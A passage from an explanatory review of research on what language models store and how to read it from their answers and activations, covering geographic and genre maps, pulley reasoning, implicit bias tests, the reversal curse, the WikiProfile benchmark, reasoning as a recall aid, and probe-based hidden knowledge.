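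Post-training made a large difference too. A version of Qwen specialised for programming drew a much worse map than the ordinary version built on the same base model. We can't tell from the maps whether it lost geographical information or became worse at producing it in response to this question.

### Musical genres on eight scales

Rothenfusser and Blando (2025), in *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, tried to recover an arrangement with more than two dimensions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to place 50 musical genres on eight scales that Spotify uses to describe songs, including energy, danceability and tempo. They divided each scale into six ranges, giving about 1.7 million (6⁸) possible positions.

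They asked about each genre in 47 ways, such as "Play me jazz songs" and "I'm in the mood for jazz music". The 47 requests for a genre led to only 12.5 different positions on average. The typical distance from a genre's average position was 0.156, compared with 0.765 for randomly chosen points.

Random points are an easy baseline to beat. A model with no information about music could be perfectly consistent by choosing the middle of every scale for every genre. The 47 wordings were also less varied than their number suggests, because all contained the genre's name and came with the same instructions, which listed the eight scales and their ranges.

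A comparison with 15 million songs on Spotify is more informative. The model's average position for a genre was 0.46 from the genre's average position in the Spotify data, compared with 0.66 when the researchers paired positions from the two sources at random. The model therefore had some information about how genres differ, though its answers were about three times as far from Spotify's positions as from their own average. Some of that gap may arise because Spotify assigns genres to artists, not songs.

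The experiment can't show that the model organises music along these eight scales, because the researchers supplied those scales. If the model mainly groups genres by country or decade, the answers could not have shown it. Rothenfusser and Blando acknowledge that generated text is a "very indirect way" to study a model's internal representation.

### Pulleys

A map can be accurate for a simple reason that has little to do with the structure a researcher is looking for. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, show how this can happen with pulley systems. A system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. Calculating it requires information about how the ropes and pulleys connect. Robertson and Wolff described the systems in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and gave the models only the code.

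They first asked three versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to estimate the mechanical advantage of 810 pulley systems. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys but didn't depend on the thickness of the rope or the height of the ceiling. Counting pulleys would produce this pattern, because systems with more pulleys usually have a higher mechanical advantage.

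The researchers then paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts and asked which had the greater mechanical advantage. The models chose the working system 80.7% of the time, although both had the same number of pulleys. This looks like evidence that the models represented how the parts fit together. Robertson and Wolff reported only these two experiments in a conference abstract, *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), and concluded that models may construct "latent world models" of such systems.

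A third experiment weakened that conclusion by using a false system whose parts were connected, but in which pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. The two models that were still available chose correctly 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing. They had probably detected the disorder in the jumbled diagrams without representing how force travels through a pulley system.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so we can infer little from their scores about what newer models can do. The order of the experiments matters more, because after two experiments the answers still fitted a detailed internal model of pulleys, and only a better-matched comparison showed that a simpler explanation was enough.

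### Associations behind neutral answers

Indirect prompts can also bring out associations that direct questions miss. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai et al., 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) adapted a psychological test in which people sort words into pairs of categories under time pressure. Its prompts were based on 21 studies of human stereotypes.

In one version, the model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to write a man's name, such as Ben, or a woman's name, such as Julia, next to each. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scoring, which for this example is

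score = share of career words paired with Ben + share of family words paired with Julia − 1

If the model pairs 80% of the career words with Ben and 70% of the family words with Julia, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means no overall tendency, and 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype.

According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), Bai and colleagues found that most models that passed direct tests of bias still made stereotyped pairings. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar contrast in seven models, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired positive words with "cisgender" and negative words with "transgender".

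The prompt doesn't state the stereotype, so the association must come from the weights. This makes the test better evidence of stored structure than the genre experiment, where the prompt supplied the scales. Post-training may have changed how models answer direct questions about gender without removing the word associations they learned from text.

The score doesn't measure how strong an association is. Suppose a model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.55 and "Julia" 0.45 for each career word, with the reverse for each family word. If the program always takes the more likely name, the score is 1, the same as if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. The task also forces a choice that the model might never make in an ordinary conversation. And the result depends on how the model answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that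 reasoning before answering reduced the bias in some cases. *Could you be wrong* describes ChatGPT pointing out the bias in its own pairings when asked to reconsider them. A stereotyped pairing is therefore evidence that the model associates the words, but doesn't show that it holds an opinion about men and women.

### Do the answers match the activations?

With an open model, researchers can check whether a map built from the model's answers resembles the arrangement inside it. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

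The researchers used two tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model received a noun and picked the two most closely related to it from 16 others. After 313 rounds, it had considered every other noun in the vocabulary. In the free-association task, it wrote five words in response to a noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun.

The responses to each noun form a vector. Suppose the only possible responses are "cat", "leash", "engine" and "road". If the model picks "cat" and "leash" for "dog", the vector for "dog" is (1, 1, 0, 0). If it picks only "cat" for "wolf", the vector is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a vector for "car" might be (0, 0, 1, 1). Cosine similarity, the dot product after scaling each vector to length 1, is 0.71 for "dog" and "wolf" and 0 for "dog" and "car". Schiekiera and colleagues also calculated cosine similarity from the model's activations for each noun and compared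 the two sets of similarities over 500,000 pairs. They then compared the response similarities with those from other models' activations, from FastText, a set of word vectors from web text, and from BERT, an older language model.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced-choice answers | 0.43 |
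| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced-choice answers clearly contain information about the internal arrangement, but a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The details match less well, since on average only one of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the forced-choice data was also among its five nearest in the activations.

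The other models' activations predicted the model's word similarities much better than its own answers did. When the researchers predicted similarities for new words from those activations and the two older sets of vectors, adding the forced-choice answers increased the explained variation by only about two percentage points. The answers do, then, contain a little information specific to the model. But someone studying a closed model might learn more about how it arranges common nouns from the activations of several open models than from asking it millions of questions.

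Free association did worse partly because the responses were so scattered that two nouns often shared few of them. Forced choice makes the model compare the same words every time. Restricting the answers can hide structure that doesn't fit the options, as with the genres, but here it made the existing structure easier to measure.

### Closer matches in narrower tasks

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a much closer match for days, months, letters and ages, using questions like those in the weekday steering experiment described earlier. When asked what day comes four days after Monday, Llama 3.1 8B gives most of the probability to Friday and most of the rest to nearby days. These small probabilities make the output distribution for Friday similar to those for Thursday and Saturday, so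 the seven distributions form a circle, as the activations do.

Distances along the curve of activations closely matched distances along the curve of outputs, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were only 0.89 and 0.53. The higher figures are probably due partly to the method, because distances along any two curves that pass through the same items in the same order will correlate strongly if the steps are fairly even. The interventions are better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve, the activations they found also followed the curve inside the model.

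In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a toy task whose correct output is known exactly. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with, for example, a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number approximated the same curve.

As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve, and the output probabilities traced a similar one. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the centre of the output distribution moved quickly, but the distribution became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The activations changed along with it, taking a matching path from one state to the other.

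In this task, outputs reveal a lot about activations but less about how the weights organise knowledge, because the prompt supplied the mean and the spread. Some of the match is also unavoidable, because Sarfati and colleagues show the curve at layer 14, near the end of the network, where fewer layers remain to change the arrangement before the model produces probabilities.

### Ratings through a story

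In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked for an arrangement in answers about ordinary text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and divided by 10, so equal chances of a 6 and an 8 would give 0.7. In one story, the happiness rating fell when a boy dropped into a hole and rose again when he rescued trapped creatures.

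The six ratings were correlated, so two dimensions captured most of the pattern. To look for the same pattern inside the model, the researchers recorded activations at the end of each sentence, before any question about emotions appeared in the prompt. A linear probe predicted the later ratings from these activations with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The information behind the ratings was therefore already in the activations before the model was asked about emotions.

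Bigelow and colleagues then measured how far apart the six emotions were in the ratings and in the activations. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.89 for six genres and 0.71 for six arbitrary concepts, including animals and magic.

That last figure is high for concepts that the researchers chose because they didn't expect them to have a clear structure. Some of the concepts are related, though, since talking animals often appear in stories about magic. The method may also have increased the correlation. The researchers located each concept by averaging over the passages rated highest for it, so the answers helped determine where the concept appeared in the activations. Six concepts also give only 15 distances, which makes a strong correlation less impressive.

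Steering provided a better test. When the researchers pushed the activations towards sadness, the ratings for anger rose and those for happiness fell. The distances between emotions in the ratings partly predicted these side effects, with a correlation of magnitude 0.65. The distances between arbitrary concepts didn't predict the side effects of steering, so a map made from the model's answers was informative about this intervention only for related concepts.

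### When the prompt supplies the structure

A regular pattern in the answers can come from something other than how the weights arrange concepts. The researchers may have built it into the scale, as in the genre experiment, or the model may be repeating descriptions from its training text. In the story experiment, distances between emotions closely matched ratings that people gave in the 1970s (a correlation of 0.93), but psychologists have written a great deal about how emotions relate, and the model could be repeating that. Repeated descriptions also come from the weights, but a model could store them as separate sentences without arranging the concepts in the same pattern.

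The prompt can also be the source. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, ran the grid experiment mentioned earlier. The prompt listed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", in the order of a random walk on the grid, and Llama 3.1 8B had to continue with a neighbour of the last word listed.

To measure how well the activations matched the grid, they used

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

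where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar activations. (Identical activations for every word would also give a low value, but the researchers checked that the words remained distinct.) As the list grew longer, E fell, and soon afterwards the model's predictions improved rapidly.

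The same thing happened with a ring. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides of the ring, because the prompt had put them there. A map of these words based on the model's predictions would accurately show the arrangement in the prompt.

Park and colleagues also put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The calendar order remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the new order appeared in the next two. But with a long enough list, the model's answers followed the new order, so in this case they didn't reveal the calendar order still present in the activations.

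### Separating the explanations

The land-or-water map is a good test case because several of the rival explanations could apply to it. The easiest check is to change the wording of the prompts. The author, henry, found that the exact phrasing made little difference, but all the prompts still used latitude and longitude. One reader suggested asking what lies a certain distance north and east of Paris, and another suggested using other languages. If the coastlines stay in place under these changes, they don't depend on one format, while the cross should disappear if it comes from repeated numbers.

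A researcher could also tell the model to answer "Water" for land and "Land" for water, or replace both labels with meaningless words. If the map reflects knowledge of geography, swapping the labels would reverse its colours but keep its shapes. If the smallest Qwen model still answered "Land" everywhere, its all-land map would reflect only a preference for that word. Comparing each map with a globe rotated by a random amount would show how much agreement a few large blobs produce by chance.

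To test whether the model is repeating published coordinates, the researcher needs to ask about relations that nobody is likely to have written down, such as whether the midpoint between two randomly chosen villages is on land. The model should answer without reasoning first, because otherwise it could calculate the midpoint and search for nearby towns. A model that had memorised only a list of places would then struggle to answer.

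The remaining checks require access to activations, which is possible for Qwen but not for GPT-4.1. The linear probes described earlier can read a landmark's location from its name, and *There is a globe in your LLM* extends them to positions on a three-dimensional globe. A researcher could train a probe on landmark names and apply it unchanged to the coordinate prompts. If the model uses the same map for both, the probe should place "49° N, 2° E" close to Paris. If the probe fails, the model may be using a separate rule for numbers, in which case the drawing would reveal little about how it arranges places.

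If the probe succeeds, the researcher can change the model's activations to test whether it uses that map to answer. They could start at a point in the Atlantic, such as 20° N, 40° W, and shift the activations in the probe's eastward direction. The answer should change from "Water" to "Land" at around 17° W, where the African coast begins. Random shifts of the same size shouldn't have this effect.

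## Why can a model know a fact in one wording and miss it in another?

If a map drawn from a model's answers has a gap, the weights may lack the information, or the question may have failed to retrieve it. The same uncertainty arises when a model misses a single fact, but single facts are easier to study because researchers can control both what a model learns and how they ask about it.

### Facts that work in one direction

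In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that the cause was general, and that a model that learns "A is B" often can't supply A when given B.

"The Reversal Curse" tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people. Some sentences put the name first (Daphne Barrington directed a certain film), and others put the description first (the composer of a certain symphony is Uriah Hawthorne). The training data had 30 wordings of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order.

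| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a prompt described someone from the name-first group, models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. But they could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the difficulty was in retrieving facts from the weights.

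The results for real people are harder to interpret. GPT-4 was right 79% of the time when asked about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. Given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues couldn't check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. But base models from the Llama family, which had no post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

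The likely cause is the training objective. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, the sentence "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from text that contains A, but not predicting A from text that contains B. The associative memory described earlier shows why the first doesn't bring the second with it. Storing Cruise's mother adds the matrix v_P k_Cᵀ, where k_C is the key for Cruise and v_P the value for Pfeiffer. Looking up Pfeiffer then gives

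(v_P k_Cᵀ) k_P = v_P (k_C · k_P)

The dot product of two unrelated keys is close to zero, and even if it weren't, the memory would return Pfeiffer again. To return Cruise, it needs a second entry, v_C k_Pᵀ. Real models are more complicated, but Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation, in which training adds information about B to the representation of A but doesn't add information about A to the representation of B.

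Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more training text doesn't fully solve the problem. A few facts appear very often and most appear rarely, so even trillions of tokens leave many facts stated in only one order. To address this, they trained on each text a second time with the word order reversed but the names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

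### Memorised text that doesn't answer questions

Recall can fail even when the question and the training text have the same order. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on invented biographies of 100,000 people. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested the models on the other half.

The next part of *Physics of Language Models* reports that when the training data had one biography per person, the models memorised the text but answered only 9.7% of questions about it correctly. Accuracy rose to more than 96% when the data had five versions of each biography, reworded and with the sentences in random order.

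Probes suggested that when each person had only one biography, the models tied a fact such as an employer to the whole preceding text, which a question doesn't supply. When the wording and order varied, the person's name was the only reliable cue, and probes could read the employer from the activations at the name alone. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the others, so the models had learned a general way of attaching facts to names.

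### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often large models have this problem with real facts. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, with ten questions about each, and gave it to 13 models. The models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without. (Reasoning here means writing intermediate text before the answer.)

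One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten tasks check whether the model has encoded this fact. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia text from just before Paterson's name. In the other, it gets the same text followed by a question about the bassist.

Four more questions leave out the article. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two ask for the band. Calderon and colleagues call the bassist questions "direct" and the band questions "reverse", because the original text names the band before the bassist. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions.

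The grade for a question q is the share of correct answers among those that a grading model could mark as right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks that include the article text. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions that don't include the article text. Calderon and colleagues always measured encoding without reasoning, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

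| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The last three columns count only encoded facts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly everything in the test, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. In the Gemma family, the larger model encoded far more facts than the smaller one, but it also had a larger share of facts that it encoded but couldn't recall.

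The definitions account for some of this gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time but all of four questions only 66% of the time, even though the questions are equally hard. The article text may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but a passage about a Scottish band from the 1980s still narrows down who the bassist could be.

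But the failures were more common for obscure facts and reversed questions, a pattern the definitions alone wouldn't produce. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed.

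Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. But these tests compared overall success rates, so they would not detect a model that failed on different facts in each wording. They could also miss small shifts in probability, because a question counts as passed whether the model gets five of eight answers right or all eight.

### Recognising a name without producing it

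Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models, but in multiple-choice form they were easier for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it in one.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler explanation. A multiple-choice question contains the answer, so the model can start from there. If the options for "Which band did Bobby Paterson help form?" include Love and Money, the model can recall the band's members in the usual direction, from band to member, and find Paterson among them without needing a link from Paterson to the band.

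Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the invented people from Berglund and colleagues' experiment, then gave them descriptions and asked for the names.

| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3% to 3.9% | 64.8% to 78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6% to 94.2% | 22.3% to 31.4% |

The first row repeats the pattern in WikiProfile. In the second row, models that could produce a name in answer to an open question did little better than chance at picking the same name from a list. This wouldn't happen if multiple choice were just an easier test of the same stored fact.

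This result makes sense if the models start from the names in the options. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, between 70% and 97% of the facts they wrote began with a name. Starting from a name works after name-first training. After description-first training, the model can recall Uriah Hawthorne when given the symphony, but it can't recall the symphony when it starts from his name. In one example, the model wrongly credited the symphony to Xavier Pendleton, another name on the list, and chose that option.

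So a correct multiple-choice answer is evidence that the weights link the two names in some direction, but not necessarily in the direction of the question.

### Does each question format need its own storage?

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a question's format also determines which weights supply the answer. They first studied the order in which abilities appear during training, using 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B and 230 facts about capitals, languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians. They tested each fact in six formats: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false.

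If all the formats draw on one stored fact, a model that has the fact and can handle a format should be able to use the two together. Elhelo and colleagues write this as

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

where E(f, t) is the training step at which fact f first works in format t, E(f, other) is the first step at which it works in any other format, and E(t) is the step at which the model becomes competent in format t. For example, if a model can complete "The capital of France is" from step 80,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

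In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the model still could not answer correctly about the fact in the new format by the expected step. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%. Facts that a model first answered correctly in an open format carried over to other formats much more often than facts it first answered correctly in multiple choice.

Some of these failures may have little to do with storage. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as competent in a format once it could retrieve 25% of the facts that way. At that point the model might still be bad at multiple choice in general, and might miss the fact about France until it improved. A separate analysis of the finished 7B model partly addresses this by breaking down the variation in the log-probability of the right answer. The fact accounted for 35% of the variation, the format for 3%, and particular combinations of fact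 and format for another 23%. A general weakness in one format would count towards the 3%. The remaining 39% came from differences between ten wordings of the same question, so wording did affect individual answers in this model.

### Three tests for a fact's components

Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, for the parts that support one fact in one format, such as France's official language in an open-ended question. For each combination of fact and format, they used a training procedure to select a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons, then tested that set on wordings the procedure hadn't used.

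The set had to be necessary, so they zeroed its activations and checked whether the model could still give the answer.

It also had to be sufficient. They replaced "France" in the question with a meaningless string such as "xx", which left the model unable to tell which country the question was about. Then they copied in the activations of the chosen components from a run with the original question and measured

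recovery = (accuracy after copying − accuracy with "xx") / (original accuracy − accuracy with "xx")

If accuracy falls from 100% to 10% and copying raises it to 82%, the recovery is 72/90, or 80%.

Finally, the set had to be specific. Switching it off shouldn't affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format, and copying its activations shouldn't restore either.

The results for official languages in OLMo-2-7B are typical. Switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on other formats and other facts fell by at most 8%. Copying activations recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. (A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better than on the original question.)

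This is good evidence that a model's answer can depend on different components in different formats, but weaker evidence that each format has its own copy of the fact. The chosen heads and neurons might instead connect a certain kind of question about France to information that all formats share. The sufficiency test doesn't rule this out, since the copied activations may already contain an answer that other components retrieved.

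The procedure also searched specifically for sets that don't interfere with other formats, so finding them doesn't show how much the formats share elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute, and that they didn't count how many sets could support the same fact. Redundant computation paths like those in the Angela Merkel example could exist within a single format. Their experiments on components also used only facts the models answered reliably in every format, which leaves out the obscure facts that cause the most trouble in WikiProfile.

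### How reasoning recovers a fact

Reasoning can help a model remember a fact, such as when someone joined a hall of fame, as well as work through a proof or a calculation. In WikiProfile, reasoning let models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know without reasoning, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If the models were mainly working out answers from other information, the difference should have been smaller. Reasoning also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

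*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations. One is that the extra text gives the model more computation, because its layers can process information at every added token before the answer. The other is priming, in which writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve.

They used models that can run with reasoning on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. To measure the effect of computation alone, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the repeated sentence. On a second set, EntityQuestions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

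Turning reasoning on might have caused this improvement by itself, since the model may work better in the mode that its training favoured. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also tried a single "Let me think.", which keeps reasoning on but adds almost no computation. Repeating the sentence many times worked better than using it once. In one case, the model gave the right year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, 2018, with many copies of the sentence, but the wrong year with one copy or no reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of repetition stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real reasoning.

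To isolate priming, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning and removed any that repeated the question or stated the answer. They then gave the model the remaining list with reasoning turned off. As a control, they used meaningless text of about the same length, which allows similar computation but provides no facts. The facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text, and a short list recovered most of the benefit of full reasoning.

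One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person. Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra, but given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. Texts about Nepal's monarchy often list the kings in order, so the list probably recreates a context like the one in which the model learned the tenth. This would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models can complete a Wikipedia passage but fail on a bare question about it.

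Reasoning may also help because it seems to draw on components that a direct answer in the same format doesn't use. Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on questions about landmarks. Switching off the components for a question's own format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the components for a different format reduced accuracy by at most 8% without reasoning and by 11% to 31% with it. Changing the prompt's language may also reach different components, and *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) treats this as a way to find facts that an English prompt misses.

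Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained models to add linking facts from their own weights to questions with incomplete background information. A second model, whose weights stayed fixed, then tried to answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. A language model acting as judge found that more than half of the added facts drew on knowledge that direct prompting had missed. This supports the idea that models store more than direct questions reveal. It is weaker evidence about priming, because the training reward doesn't stop the first model from putting the answer itself into a linking fact.

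Reasoning can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in the reasoning for SimpleQA Verified questions. When all the facts were correct, 41.4% of the final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was wrong. Harder questions probably lead to more mistakes in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

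### Is a model like a database?

People often compare a model's weights to a database. A database might store Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, in the same row. A search for either name finds that row, the format of the question doesn't change what the row contains, and correcting the row corrects every later answer. Elhelo and colleagues call this a single source of truth.

Language models fail the first of these tests, and fixing the reversal curse doesn't necessarily make them pass. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines training methods that hide words in a sentence and make the model fill them in. For the invented celebrities, these methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from almost zero to 86.4% in BERT and 45.0% in Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never made the models predict the name that comes first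 in a fact, so the models needed practice predicting in that direction.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP activations for a fact and its reverse. The two remained far apart, and they found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse with a linear probe. Some distance is unavoidable because the two prompts have different answers, and a nonlinear connection could still exist. But the results look more like the model stores the fact separately for each direction than like it stores one fact it can retrieve from either direction.

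Experiments by Elhelo and colleagues show that the format of a question matters, but they don't establish whether the model has several copies of a fact or several routes to one copy. Editing a fact is also unreliable. Berglund and colleagues note that ROME, the editing method described earlier, doesn't change a fact in both directions, and Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit aimed at one format may not change the model's answers in other formats.

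A model's weights are like a database in that they contain specific information that a suitable prompt can retrieve. The comparison is misleading if readers take it to mean that every reasonable wording of a question will retrieve the same information.

### What one failed answer shows

How much a failure reveals about the weights depends on the model. WikiProfile counts a model as failing on a fact if it gets any of the four questions wrong. GPT-5 without reasoning failed on about 38% of the facts, but it had encoded about seven in eight of those. Gemma 3 1B failed on about 99% and had encoded only about one in seven of those. When Gemma failed, it usually hadn't encoded the fact, whereas GPT-5 usually had. These proportions are only a rough guide to a single wrong answer about something else, because they depend on the four-question criterion and apply to fairly prominent facts from Wikipedia.

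If a model can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a researcher can let it reason before answering, ask it who Tom Cruise's mother is, or give it the start of a biography of Cruise that stops just before her name. If the model succeeds at any of these, that suggests its weights contain the link in at least one direction, as long as the prompt doesn't give the answer away. If it fails at all of them, that is much stronger evidence that the link is missing than the first wrong answer was, although the model's activations might still contain information that its answers don't express.

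## Do models hold knowledge that their answers do not show?

A model may fail every version of a question even though its activations distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. Researchers call this hidden knowledge. Testing for it requires a definition of knowledge that applies to both activations and answers, and no standard one exists. *Beyond Questions* (2026) notes the lack of consensus and defines a model's knowledge by its output alone.

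### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the ability to rank answers. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and give every answer a score. Then

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

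One of their questions for Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table compares the correct answer with four wrong ones.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
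| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| K | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The first score is the probability that the model writes the candidate when asked the question. Three of these values round to zero, but Volvo Buses had the lowest. For the second score, the researchers show the model a proposed answer and measure how likely it is to call that answer correct. Volvo Buses ties with BMW Group, and a tie doesn't count as the right order. The third score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and the candidate together. Only the probe gives a K of 1. (The original example also accepts "Volvo" as correct, which makes eight pairs and gives K values of 0.375, 0.625 and 1.)

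K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.465, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it would have labelled all five candidates as incorrect. A perfect K therefore shows that the probe can use the activations to rank the right answer above the other candidates, but not that the activations identify it as true.

### Right answers that never appear

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and had another language model grade them. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, and in those cases they added it to the candidates.

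The probe gave a higher average K than every external score, for every model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external score had a K of 0.5, the probe would have about 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because asking it to judge candidate answers worked much better than measuring how likely it was to write them. A model can therefore recognise an answer that it rarely produces, and a different prompt can reveal some of what one set of output probabilities misses.

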